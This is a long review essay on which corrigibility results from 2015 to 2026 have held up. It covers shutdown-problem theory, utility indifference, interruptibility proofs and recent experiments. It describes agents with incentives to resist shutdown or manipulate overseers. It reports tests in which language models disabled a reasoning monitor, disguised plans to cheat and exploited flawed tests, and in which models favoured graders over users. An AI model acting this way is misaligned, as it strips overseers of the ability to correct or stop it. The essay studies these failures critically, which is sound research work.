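# Which corrigibility results from 2015 to 2026 have held up

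## The shutdown problem and four ways to test a result about it

An AI system is corrigible if it tolerates or assists correction by the people responsible for it, whether they repair its code, change its goal or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (2015) introduced the term to AI research. It was written by Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Programmers who found a bug in an AI system at that time could simply stop it and rewrite it. The four researchers asked what would happen once a system could foresee the correction and interfere with it.

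Under their definition, a corrigible agent at least tolerates, and preferably helps, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off. It does not manipulate or deceive them. If a safety measure such as a shutdown button breaks, the agent tends to repair it or at least report the fault. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it rewrites itself or builds new systems. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, summarize this as whether the agent will cooperate when its designers try to fix something they got wrong.

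Most of the theory concerns a smaller task, the shutdown problem, which is to design an agent that shuts down when told to, does not try to prevent or cause the instruction, and otherwise works competently. Since 2015, researchers have proposed methods for making an agent indifferent to its own shutdown, proved theorems about learning agents that people interrupt, and built game models in which a robot defers to people because it is unsure what they want. Others have proved that most goals favour power and survival, or that ordinary rational agents will interfere with a shutdown button. The newest proposals describe agents that do not rank long lives against short ones.

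### Why a goal gives a reason to stay on

The theory usually describes an agent by a utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number. The agent calculates an action's expected utility by multiplying each possible outcome's number by its probability and adding the results. An expected utility maximiser picks the action with the highest expected utility.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker faces a 60 per cent chance of rain. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella is worth 5, getting wet is worth 0, and staying dry with free hands is worth 10. Taking the umbrella scores 5 whatever the weather, and leaving it at home scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three values are instead 4, 2 and 8, taking the umbrella scores 4 and leaving it scores 4.4, so the walker leaves it, although the outcomes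 are ranked the same. The choice depends on the sizes of the values as well as their ranking, so a designer who assigns a value to "switched off" has to choose that value carefully.

Suppose the designer attaches no value to shutdown. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, imagines a chess robot whose utility function rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. An unplugged robot wins none. To use invented numbers, suppose the robot expects 100 wins if it stays on, there is a 30 per cent chance that someone unplugs it before it has played any games, and guarding the plug would take the time in which it would win five. Leaving the plug alone then gives 70 expected wins, and guarding it gives 95. Saying that the robot "has an incentive to avoid shutdown" means only that avoiding shutdown scores higher, not that the robot is afraid or has a will to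 live.

The same calculation applies to changes to the goal. Omohundro's robot would resist an edit that made it play checkers as well, since it would then play less chess. Soares and colleagues add that an agent would resist such a change even if it knew its programmers had meant to give it a different goal, because the change is bad according to its current utility function. This raises a worry about deception, since such an agent scores higher if its programmers believe that nothing needs fixing.

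Soares and colleagues thought it generally unsatisfactory to address the problem by subtracting points when an agent deceives people or blocks the button. The penalty leaves the original incentive in place, so the agent scores best by finding a way to influence its programmers that falls outside the written definition of deception. The researchers compare this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to counteract the heating coil. They wanted a design in which the incentive never arises.

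In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), Omohundro reports that his nine-year-old nephew could explain the informal argument to friends, while some very smart adults kept disputing it vociferously. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) splits the argument into three steps: self-preservation raises the chance of success for a wide range of goals; so agents with those goals will probably pursue self-preservation; so they will probably avoid shutdown. He objects to the move from the first step to the second. An agent may have many final goals at once, possibly including respect for people's wishes. Staying on can serve one of those goals and still set back the agent's goals overall, so the conclusion depends on which goals the agent has and how much weight each carries.

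This objection doesn't apply to the chess robot, because its designer gave it a single goal that doesn't include what people want. For an agent with richer goals, the argument must also assume that the agent gives too little weight to what people want or is badly mistaken about it. Much of the disagreement over shutdown is about whether that assumption is reasonable.

### Five requirements and a toy button

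Soares and colleagues turned the problem into a specification. The programmers have a first attempt at a utility function for normal work, which may contain mistakes. They also have a second function that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine the two into one utility function that meets at least these requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the shutdown button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
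3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to cause the press in some other way.
4. It builds subagents and successors only in so far as they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise it pursues its normal goal.

The list drops the definition's duty to repair a broken button and adds a ban on causing the button to be pressed. The ban guards against an agent that values shutdown too highly. If such an agent could not reach its own button, it might deliberately cause harm so that its programmers would press it.

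The fourth requirement exists because switching off one machine may not be enough. Everitt and colleagues give the case of an agent that has started copies of its own code on other computers, where the copies may never get the shutdown message. Soares and colleagues saw that this requirement also conflicts with the fifth. Making sure that its successors obey takes the agent's time away from its normal goal. Letting it spend as long as it takes is a poor solution, since it could then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it can still shut down.

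Even "shut down" is hard to define. For an agent halfway through constructing a building, it could mean stopping the heavy machinery at once, perhaps endangering people nearby, or taking down what it has built, with parts of the agent running for days after the order. Soares and colleagues assumed that the programmers already had a correct utility function for safe shutdown, and called the assumption unrealistic. They tried several ways of combining the two functions and found none that met all five requirements.

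They also stated twice that the button was a toy model, small enough to analyse, and that they did not expect their methods to end up as a real button on a machine. In their formal version, the agent acts once, sees whether the programmers have pressed the button, and acts once more. They thought it quite likely that the eventual theory of corrigible reasoning would look nothing like a combination of two utility functions.

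A toy model like the one in the 2015 work fails if the difficulty it exposes is an artifact of the model and disappears once the agent has a different structure. It also fails if its lessons do not carry over to the systems people want to correct. The 2015 work is not refuted by the fact that real AI systems have no shutdown button, or that no company has adopted one of its formulas.

### States, policies and rewards

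Much of the later work replaces the two-move story with a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each next state, and a reward, which is a number the agent collects at every step. A discount factor below one makes later rewards count for less. At 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 81 per cent as much as an immediate one. A policy specifies what the agent does in each state, and the optimal policy has the highest expected total of discounted reward.

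*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) illustrates these parts with a small grid. An agent has to reach a target square, and its path crosses a tile that may, at random, send a shutdown request. A button elsewhere on the grid disables such requests. A state records where the agent is and whether it has pushed the button. The actions are moving and accepting or refusing a request. The designer wants the policy "walk straight to the target and accept any request on the way."

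If the only reward is for reaching the target, the best policy walks straight there and refuses any request. If the designer forbids refusal, the best policy makes a detour to push the button first. If the designer pays the agent for accepting requests, the best policy can loop back over the tile to trigger one. These three policies violate requirements 1, 2 and 3 respectively, on a board with only one tile and one button. Hudson's paper then proposes a remedy and still measures it against the 2015 list.

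A partially observed MDP, or POMDP, is an MDP in which the agent sees only part of the state. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses POMDPs to claim, more generally, that no single reward signal can secure all five requirements on the same list across a whole class of environments.

### Goals that people write and goals that training leaves behind

In all these models, the agent's goal is whatever its designer wrote down. But engineers train a neural network by letting it act, computing a reward, and adjusting the network's internal numbers so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. The reward function guides these adjustments, but nobody copies it into the network as a goal, so researchers have to find out by experiment what the network ends up pursuing.

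*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) retells a well-known example of an agent that earned its reward by collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right. During training, nobody could have distinguished this from learning to collect the coin.

To study the effect systematically, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach a coloured shape in a maze, most of them on one object first and then on another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, many of them unfamiliar, and recorded which one it reached first. Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, shape tended to matter more than colour, and reversing the order of the stages could change the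 result considerably. They also fitted a single score to every object for each agent, and these scores predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of pairs not used to fit them. This is some support for describing trained agents by something like a utility function, provided one measures the function rather than assuming it equals the reward.

Language models complicate the problem because they have read about training and can represent the process that grades them. Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research, took successive snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run without safety training. They trained two copies of each snapshot further on invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style while an authority such as the user or the developer preferred the opposite. The other copy's documents swapped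 these preferences. Later snapshots followed the grader more than earlier ones did. In a separate test, a model from late in training had to produce a random odd number, but it answered 4 when a stray block of text next to the request indicated that a grader rewarded even numbers.

A reward for coins can produce an agent that runs to the right, and a reward for good code can produce a model that attends to its grader. A theorem about an agent with a given utility function therefore does not automatically apply to a network trained with that function as its reward.

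### Four tests

People who disagree about whether a corrigibility result has held up are often asking different questions about it. This section separates four of those questions.

One test is whether the proof is correct. A theorem has the form "if the agent and its surroundings meet these conditions, this behaviour follows", and a reader can check the derivation without any view about real AI. The check should include the theorem's exact wording, because later authors sometimes repeat a broader claim than the one in the original paper. For a proposed design, the equivalent test is whether the agent behaves as its inventor claims within the inventor's own model.

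One test is whether a result's assumptions survive objections. In his paper, for example, Thorstad questions whether the premises of two shutdown theorems would hold for the agents that people worry about, such as one that has just received an urgent and well-explained request to stop. He leaves the derivations alone. A premise may be false of such agents, or so strong that anyone who grants it has already granted most of the conclusion.

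Another test is whether the formal property matches the behaviour people want. In Hudson's grid, the agent that disables the requests first still satisfies the precise property "never refuses a request". People also sometimes disagree about which behaviour they want. Thorstad drops the rule against an agent causing its own shutdown, arguing that an agent about to cause a catastrophe should perhaps encourage people to switch it off. A design that meets all five of the 2015 requirements could still fall short of his standard.

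The remaining question is whether the result describes trained systems or helps anyone build one. A theorem that predicts nothing about present language models may still suggest a reward function that engineers can use in training. Another may explain observed behaviour without offering any way to change it.

A result can be proved and still fail on trained systems, as an invented example shows. A robot mower works on a lawn of 400 square metres. Its utility function gives one point for each square metre it mows and subtracts 1,000 points if it moves after a stop signal. It can be proved that once the signal has come, every policy that maximises expected utility stands still, because moving gains at most 400 points and loses 1,000. A manufacturer then trains a neural network to drive the mower, using these numbers as the reward. In every training session, the person who sends the signal is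 standing on the porch, and the network learns to stop when it sees someone there. When a customer later sends the signal by phone from the office, the mower keeps going. The theorem is still true of any agent that maximises that utility function, but the trained network doesn't maximise it, and the proof doesn't show how to train one that does.

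## Utility indifference: paying the agent for being shut down

A chess robot guards its plug because it can't win games while unplugged. Utility indifference leaves the robot's goal in place and credits the robot with the utility it would lose by being shut down, so it gains nothing by guarding the plug. Stuart Armstrong proposed the idea in 2010. "Corrigibility", the 2015 paper he wrote with three others, works out how exact the credit has to be and what still goes wrong when it is exact.

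### A fixed payment

In Soares and colleagues' two-move model, people may press the shutdown button between the agent's first and final actions. The simplest way to combine the two utility functions is to score the episode by U_N, for normal work, if nobody presses the button, and by U_S, for shutdown, if somebody does. U_S assigns a fixed utility to shutting down and a lower utility to any other final action, so an agent that has seen the button pressed will shut down. The problem is that the agent's first action can change how likely the press is.

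Take some invented numbers. Normal work earns 10 if nobody presses, and there is an even chance that somebody will. The agent could give up a tenth of its earnings to hide the button, which cuts the chance of a press to 10 per cent. It could also give up a tenth to behave alarmingly, which raises the chance to 90 per cent. Its expected utility depends on the payment for shutting down:

| First action | Payment of 5 | Payment of 10 | Payment of 12 |
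|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 7.5 | 10 | 11 |
| Hide the button | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.3 |
| Behave alarmingly | 5.4 | 9.9 | 11.7 |

Theorem 1 of the 2015 paper shows that if some costly action makes a press of the shutdown button less likely, a low enough payment will make the agent prefer that action to working normally. Theorem 2 shows that if a costly action makes a press more likely, a high enough payment will make the agent take it. The philosopher Elliott Thornley later generalised both theorems.

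With these numbers, the agent behaves well for any payment between 7.75 and 10.25. But if hiding the button or causing alarm reduces its earnings by only a hundredth, the safe range shrinks to about 9.8 to 10.0. The less the agent loses by manipulation, the closer the payment must be to what normal work would have earned.

Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, reproduced this balance in a simulated car factory. The agent running the factory gets a reward of 2 for each petrol car and 1 for each electric car. At some point people decide to end petrol car production and press a button, after which each new petrol car gives the agent a reward of −2. At every step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby to hasten or delay the press. With these rewards, it lobbied for delay. When one act of lobbying could delay the press by five steps, the agent kept the button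 unpressed for the whole run by lobbying once every five steps. Holtman then varied the reward for electric cars after the press. At 1.5 the agent still lobbied for delay, at 2 it stopped lobbying, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

Even if a designer found that value in advance, it would stop being correct once the agent's prospects changed. Soares and colleagues point out that if an initially indifferent agent wins the lottery, it has more to lose from shutdown and so gains a reason to prevent it. If its prospects collapse instead, it gains a reason to get itself shut down.

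### A payment that the agent recalculates

Armstrong's answer was to have the agent work out the payment for itself. In the 2015 version, the agent still scores an episode without a press by U_N. After a press it scores the episode by U_S plus a correction term, which depends on the first action, a1:

f(a1) = E[U_N | no press; a1] − E[U_S | press; a1]

Here E[U_N | no press; a1] is the utility the agent expects from normal work if it takes action a1 and nobody presses the button. The formula adds that amount as compensation and subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down.

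If nobody presses the button, a first action a1 is worth E[U_N | no press; a1]. If somebody does, it is worth E[U_S | press; a1] + f(a1). Substituting the formula for f(a1) cancels the two U_S terms and leaves E[U_N | no press; a1] again, so the probability of a press doesn't affect the action's value. In the example above, working normally is now worth 10 and each kind of manipulation 9, no matter how likely each action makes a press.

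By the time the agent chooses its final action, f(a1) is constant and cannot affect the choice, so an agent that has seen the button pressed maximizes expected U_S (Theorem 3). Before the press, it ranks first actions only by E[U_N | no press; a1], and it will not sacrifice any of that quantity to make a press more or less likely (Theorem 4). It therefore behaves like an agent that pursues U_N and is certain that nobody will press the button (Theorem 5).

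The proofs are short and correct. The agent can predict that the shutdown button will be pressed, but the prediction doesn't affect what it does beforehand. This causes both of the failures that Soares and colleagues went on to describe.

### The coin and the bulldozer

In the first of these failures, an agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. It can watch the toss, for an expected utility of 5, or build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The agent builds the arm because the button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, which makes E[U_N | no press; a1] equal to 10.

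The coin still lands tails half the time, but the arm then presses the button, and the correction term gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, which is now 10. An agent like this can take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in every case but the best one. If it can't reach the button, it could do damage whenever it is unlucky so that people shut it down. It also has a reason to tamper with people who would shut it down after good news. These incentives violate the requirements that the agent neither cause nor prevent the press. Theorem 4 still holds, because it covers only manipulation that lowers E[U_N | no press; a1], and building the arm raises it.

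The other failure is that the agent may leave machines running after it is shut down. Suppose it is writing software for bulldozers and other heavy machinery on a building site, and could make the machines halt when someone presses the button. In this invented example, the halting feature takes a little time and lowers the expected value of normal work from 100 to 99.99. Without the feature, a press leaves the machines running, which U_S scores at −1,000 instead of 0. If the agent includes the feature and someone presses the button, it gets 0 plus a correction of 99.99. If it leaves the feature out, it gets −1,000 plus a correction of 1,100, for a total of 100, so it leaves the feature out. Theorem 6 shows that, in general, the agent prefers the action that is better for normal work, however small the gain and however bad the result after a press.

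Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of conditional reasoning might solve the coin problem. They were less hopeful about Theorem 6, because the same term that makes the agent indifferent also compensates it for the damage.

### Changing what the agent supposes

Versions of utility indifference differ in when the agent calculates its compensation and what it assumes when it does. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey describes Armstrong's original principle as compensating a system with whatever it would expect, by its own estimate, had it not shut down. He also tries a naive reading in which the system calculates the compensation once it has reached the button. This does not necessarily remove the system's incentive to avoid the button on the way there, or to turn itself into an agent that has no button. In one example, a slight disadvantage to going around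 the button was enough to make the system accept shutdown, but this result depended on such details. Carey suggests instead compensating the system with what it would expect if it avoided shutdown altogether.

According to Soares and colleagues, the version Armstrong published in 2015 avoids the failure in Theorem 6, but the agent still acts on false beliefs and takes bad gambles. For instance, an agent that acts as if nobody will press the shutdown button might bet its budget at terrible odds that nobody will.

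Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, separate three aims that such methods can serve. The first is to make a reward depend on an event without giving the agent a reason to influence the event's probability. The second is "effective disbelief", in which the agent behaves as though an event could never happen. The third is to switch the agent smoothly from one reward function to another without the agent anticipating the change. A shutdown button calls for the first aim, which the 2015 correction term tries to achieve through the second. As the coin example showed, the correction term does not fully succeed, and it also leaves the agent unprepared for a press.

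Causal reasoning can separate them. The expression E[U_N | no press] treats the unpressed button as evidence, which in the coin example is evidence of heads. One can instead ask what would happen if something outside the example held the button up regardless of how the coin landed. This intervention is usually written do(no press). It leaves the coin at even odds, so the arm is worth 5, the same as watching.

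In *Human Control*, Carey and Everitt (2023) describe a design of this kind, called causal indifference, which they credit to Jessica Taylor. The agent maximises E[U_N | do(no press)] + E[U_S | do(press)], so it plans for both cases without treating either as something it can make more likely. In the heavy machinery example, including the halting feature scores 99.99 + 0 and leaving it out scores 100 − 1,000, so the agent includes it. This fixes both the failure in Theorem 6 and the coin problem. The weight on each case is still arbitrary. With equal weights, the agent prepares as thoroughly for a press that will almost certainly never come as for one due tomorrow. Soares and colleagues had asked how much an agent should devote to staying easy to shut down, and in this design the designer decides that by choosing the weights.

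### Holtman's corrigibility layer

Holtman went further, claiming that a layer could add corrigibility to any utility maximiser, however advanced, and offered a proof that it works in a large set of "non-hostile" worlds. When the button is pressed, his correction term adds the utility that an agent devoted to normal work could still obtain from the current state of the world, and subtracts the utility that an agent devoted to shutdown could obtain from the same state. An agent that has just lost a gamble therefore receives only what it could still have obtained after losing, so it gains nothing by tying the button press to the gamble's outcome.

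Holtman also found a more basic defect in the 2015 term. If the agent is certain that people are about to press, "no press" has probability zero, and an expectation conditional on it is undefined, like division by zero. This happens routinely in the factory simulation. When he gave the agent correction terms modelled on the 2015 one, it behaved as Soares and colleagues had predicted. It built the arm and gambled even with only a 30 per cent chance of doubling that step's output and a 70 per cent chance of producing nothing. With the new term, the agent did not lobby at any of the lobbying strengths tested.

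The agent still planned as though the button did not exist. Although it knew that people would press the button after step six, it spent that step upgrading a petrol line that it would never use. It also refused to give up one car to stop a process that would later wreck its ability to build electric cars, which it would need after the press. Holtman added a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the world is in a state from which a shutdown agent could not achieve some minimum score. The agent then gave up the car to stop the process. When offered a stoppable and an unstoppable second assembly line at the same price, it chose the stoppable one.

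Holtman's model also improves on the 2015 one by putting the utility function inside the world, where the agent can rewrite it. Soares and colleagues had put it outside, where nothing could alter it. Holtman proved that his agent has a reason not to rewrite its utility function. If the agent altered its own shutdown goal, its successor would perform worse by the standard of the original goal after the button was pressed, but the correction term would still subtract the full value of performing well. The agent would lose the difference, provided there is some chance of a press.

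Holtman concludes that the agent satisfies all five of the 2015 requirements and a sixth of his own, that it preserve the equipment it needs to shut down. The proofs establish only that the agent acts like a shutdown agent after the button is pressed and like a normal agent (with the added penalty) before, and they assume it can always keep its reward function intact. Whether the agent leaves the button alone depends on engineering. If disabling the button reduces production even slightly, the agent leaves it alone, but when Holtman let pressing or disabling the button raise production by 1 per cent, the agent pressed or disabled it. His claim that the agent meets the requirement on subagents rests partly on an expectation that advanced agents will have an incentive to keep control of their helpers anyway. The penalty would not apply to an unstoppable production line that made only petrol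 engines, because the shutdown function counts finished cars.

The first proof assumes that the world responds in the same way whichever reward function the agent has. Without that assumption, the agent benefits from building a device that detects a pure shutdown agent and sabotages it. No such agent will ever run the factory, but the correction term subtracts an estimate of how well one would perform, so the sabotage shrinks the subtraction and increases the agent's compensation. Holtman calls this virtual self-sabotage and gives a revised term that removes it. He found the problem because he could not complete the proof without the assumption, which suggests that proofs are worth attempting even in toy worlds.

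Whether this amounts to corrigibility depends on how broadly the term is defined. In Holtman's favour, he took the formal requirements from the paper that introduced the term, and any proof about an agent needs some boundary conditions. But that paper's informal definition also requires an agent that does not deceive its programmers and that helps them find faults, and Holtman's agent has no such disposition. His model also supplies a variable that is true exactly when people have pressed the button. A system that learns its own picture of the world would need some way to link that variable to people pressing the button rather than, say, a box falling on it, and the proof does not show how. Holtman also reports a case, from a companion paper, in which an agent that meets all six requirements may still lobby "for other reasons". He solved most of a well-defined problem, but the claim about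 arbitrarily advanced agents holds only for agents and worlds that fit the model.

### Whether people still know when to press

Lobbying for other reasons is the subject of Carey and Everitt's main objection. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time a person spends talking to it. It could ignore a request to close, but it could also steer the conversation so that the request never comes. To rule out both, they define a property called shutdown instructability, which has three parts:

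- The agent is obedient: it would certainly shut down if the person asked, and so would any subagents.
- It ensures vigilance: the person asks for shutdown whenever, on the information they have, they would expect to do worse with the agent running than with it off.
- It is cautious: shutting it down would not leave the person below a neutral level of expected utility.

The clause on caution rules out an agent that obeys every order and keeps everyone informed, yet makes itself so indispensable that no sensible person would switch it off. Carey and Everitt prove that a shutdown instructable agent never leaves the person below the neutral level in expectation. They also define a weak version, in which the agent obeys every request that actually arises but might not have obeyed others.

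The definition differs from the 2015 one in describing what the agent does rather than what it is trying to do, which makes it easier to test. Whether an agent meets it also depends on the user, since the same agent may leave one user vigilant and another confused. The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure cancer while talking people into giving it more computing power, as long as they are better off on balance.

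Under Proposition 16, the 2015 form of indifference achieves the weak version if the penalty for staying on after a request is large enough and three conditions hold. First, anything the agent might do early on to maximise its normal reward, supposing that no request comes, must leave the person vigilant and the agent able to obey later. Second, a request and the absence of one must both always have some probability. Third, shutting down must never be harmful in expectation.

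These conditions are strong. Accepting them means assuming most of what we wanted to find out, namely that the agent's ordinary work will leave people well informed and the off switch working. Causal indifference requires less. If an obedient policy is available, the agent will find it and satisfy the full definition. But this still assumes that an indifferent agent keeps the person vigilant.

Carey and Everitt give an example in which the assumption fails. A person is equally likely to want the system on or off, and will say so truthfully unless the system manipulates them, in which case they may not ask for a shutdown they want. Manipulating them also earns the system a small, separate reward. Both kinds of indifferent agent manipulate the person and then follow whatever instruction the person gives. Carey and Everitt calculate that this leaves the person with an expected utility of −1/4,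 below the neutral level. The interference with the person's decision is a side effect of pursuing the small reward, and indifference gives the agent no reason to avoid it.

Carey and Everitt's own algorithm maximises any reward subject to obedience, vigilance and caution as hard constraints. It works by construction, but checking vigilance and caution requires the person's true utility function. As they acknowledge, designers who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it.

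### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

The most recent design in this family calculates reward as if the agent refuses to shut down, rather than as if nobody presses the button. In the grid example, where a tile on the way to a target may send a shutdown request, Hudson gives every action two versions, one that refuses any request arriving during the action and one that accepts it. Refusing carries no penalty, so an agent trying to avoid shutdown gains nothing from a detour to disable the requests. The transformed goal then scores both versions of an action by the long-run reward the agent would expect from the refusing version, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

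Suppose, with invented numbers, that walking straight to the target is worth 10 if the agent refuses a request and 5 if it accepts, and that taking a detour to disable the requests first is worth 9 either way. If accepting gives the agent the value of refusing plus a bonus of 1, walking straight scores 11 if it accepts and 10 if it refuses, while the detour scores 10 if it accepts and 9 if it refuses. The agent therefore walks straight to the target and accepts any request on the way, as the designer intended.

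The agent is also myopic, so it maximises only its immediate reward. It can still plan ahead, because that reward is a prediction of long-run value under the original goal. It receives the reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out, so it can't raise the reward for that choice by changing its own goal or the predictor. The coin trick also fails, because an arm that requests shutdown on tails is worthless to an agent that assumes it will refuse.

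Hudson proves that the transformation makes any goal corrigible if the goal places no value on its own preservation. Corrigible here means that guaranteeing the goal's survival would not change which actions are best. Until someone requests an update, the agent performs as well by the original goal as it would have without the transformation. No other corrigible goal does better when updates leave the goal in place. The performance result assumes that the world responds to what the agent does and not to which goal it holds, much as Holtman's first proof did. In both designs, if the agent can block updates without losing anything its goal values, doing so is not strictly worse than leaving them alone, so designers must make sure that tampering always involves some such loss.

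Successor agents need separate treatment here too. Hudson's extension lets the agent refuse updates on behalf of any agents it creates and imposes a large penalty for creating incorrigible ones. It assumes that a list of the actions that would create incorrigible agents is available. For the near term, Hudson suggests approximating this list with actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal.

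Hudson cites the earlier indifference work mainly for its limits. He objects that safe interruptibility, a relative of indifference for learning agents, works only if the model of the world leaves out the agent and its shutdown signals, and that a balancing term in a 2020 paper by Holtman has a similar problem. The second objection does not apply to another Holtman paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, because there the reward function is part of the world.

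In a first experiment, small neural networks learned to cross a grid containing a tile that, 90 per cent of the time, sent a shutdown request they were supposed to obey. Over 64 training runs, agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 to 92 per cent of tests, about as often as a request came. Four alternatives, including plain training and extra rewards for accepting, stayed below 10 per cent. These results somewhat overstate the transformation's advantage. One alternative gave a reward of 128 for accepting shutdown and only 32 for reaching the target, so an agent that had learned its reward properly would have accepted. That alternative and two others mostly kept refusing requests, as they had in the practice runs before their main training. The fourth could not refuse, and in most tests it pushed the button that disabled the requests. In a second experiment, on fruit picking,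 a large reward for accepting updates worked nearly as well as the transformation, with 96 per cent of updates accepted compared with 98. Its main fault was that the agent passed over ripe fruit to look for updates.

Hudson also tested the idea on three language models, Kimi-K2.5, GPT-OSS-120B and GLM-5-Turbo. The models received coding tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. They were warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the prompt told them to pass the tests and mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they disabled it in 73 per cent of cases. When the prompt gave them the transformed version of the same goal, that figure fell to 1 per cent, and attempts to disguise their reasoning fell from 17 per cent to almost none. They still cheated about nine times in ten, which the original goal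 encouraged.

This is evidence that current models can understand the transformed goal and will mostly act on it when told to. It is weaker evidence for the theory, because the theory is about agents that maximise a reward, and these models were following a description of one. Hudson expects that training on the transformed reward would instil the behaviour more robustly, but leaves that experiment for later.

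## Interruptibility theorems for learning agents

Utility indifference changes what an agent is rewarded for. An agent that learns by trial and error poses a further problem, because every interruption becomes part of the experience it learns from. In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau of Google DeepMind and Armstrong, who had proposed utility indifference, asked how people could repeatedly interrupt such an agent without teaching it to avoid interruptions.

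"Safely Interruptible Agents" gives the example of a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. It rains half the time, and then someone has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so it earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, less than the 0.6 for sorting. The robot learns to stay indoors, even though its owners set a higher reward for carrying boxes because that work matters more.

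Armstrong's earlier answer was to compensate the agent with extra reward. He and Orseau instead treated an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's own behaviour. For a while the agent follows an interruption policy, such as stopping or stepping back from a cliff. If π is its ordinary policy, it chooses action a after history h with probability

θ · I(h) · π_INT(a | h) + (1 − θ · I(h)) · π(a | h)

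Here π_INT is the interruption policy, I(h) is 1 if a stop signal applies and 0 if not (it can also take values in between), and θ is the probability that the agent responds to the signal. Both I and θ belong to the agent's program and don't describe how often people press the button.

An agent is safely interruptible if the bias from interruptions vanishes in the limit. Suppose people interrupt an agent while it learns and then stop for good. From then on, its ordinary policy should earn nearly as much as the best policy for the uninterrupted task, and the shortfall should shrink to zero the longer the agent has been learning. A weaker version requires only that the average shortfall over time goes to zero. For either version, every interruption policy and every rule about when to interrupt must have some schedule for raising θ to 1 under which the condition holds.

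When the paper came out, MIRI, the institute behind the 2015 corrigibility paper, described interruptibility as an attempt to formalise one piece of corrigibility. Utility indifference deals with programmers changing an agent's final goals, while safe interruptibility deals with people intervening in its everyday activities.

### A state worth avoiding

An agent that takes interruptions into account when maximising reward is not safely interruptible. Theorem 8 shows this with an example that has two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent there, while action a earns 1 and moves it to the second state. In the second state, a earns 1 again, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

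Without interruptions, always choosing a is best, with a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 2. Always choosing b is worth 1.8. If interruptions occur at least half the time in the second state, an agent that keeps choosing a earns 1 immediately, then at most 0.5 on average, discounted to 0.25. Everything after that is worth at most 0.5, even if nobody interrupts again. The total is at most 1.75, so the agent does better by choosing b forever and never entering the second state. If the interruptions ended, it would still choose b forever, for a total of 1.8 instead of the available 2.

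The best policy for the uninterrupted task trivially meets the definition of interruptibility, so the important question is which learning methods reach that policy while people keep interrupting.

### Why Q-learning passes and Sarsa fails

Q-learning and Sarsa are two standard learning algorithms. Each keeps a table of estimates Q(s, a), the long-run reward from taking action a in state s. After every step, the algorithm moves one entry towards the reward r it has just received plus the discounted value of the next state s′. They differ in how they value that state:

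- Q-learning: r + γ · max Q(s′, a′), the value of the best action available there
- Sarsa: r + γ · Q(s′, a′), the value of the action a′ that the agent actually takes there

In the two-state example, the best action in the second state is a, whose estimate tends to 2. Q-learning uses that estimate even when an interruption has just forced the agent to take b. Its estimates for the first state therefore tend to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for a and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for b, so the agent prefers a. Interruptions affect which estimates the algorithm updates and how often, but not the values they approach. Theorem 14 proves this in general, so Q-learning is safely interruptible without modification.

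Sarsa includes the forced actions in its estimates. When it is interrupted half the time, it values the second state at no more than 1.5. It therefore values action a in the first state at no more than 1.75 and learns to choose b (Theorem 15). Orseau and Armstrong fix this with a small change, which they call Safe Sarsa. Its update uses an action drawn from the agent's ordinary policy, whatever the interrupted agent does next. They prove that Safe Sarsa learns the same values as Q-learning (Theorem 17).

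These algorithms are simple, but the worry about shutdown concerns much more capable agents. Orseau and Armstrong therefore also considered an ideal agent, designed by Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter, that learns to act optimally in any deterministic computable environment, meaning any world that a program without randomness could simulate. The agent works through a fixed list of possible worlds, following the best policy for the first one that fits everything it has observed, and occasionally explores at random. Orseau and Armstrong proved that a version that explores more often is safely interruptible in the weaker sense (Theorem 18). Its bursts of exploration grow longer, and enough of them go uninterrupted for the agent to rule out any incorrect world that would keep reducing its reward.

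This agent is uncomputable, so nobody can build it, but it is still a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable learner must come to resist interruption. It doesn't come to resist, because it plans as though it will always carry out the actions it chooses.

### What the proofs assume

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the designer has given the agent the correct reward function. Their interruptions guard against mishaps during learning, such as a robot getting caught in the rain. The 2015 work on corrigibility assumed instead that the goal may contain mistakes. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent keeps attempting whatever people keep stopping, because it doesn't learn from the interruptions.

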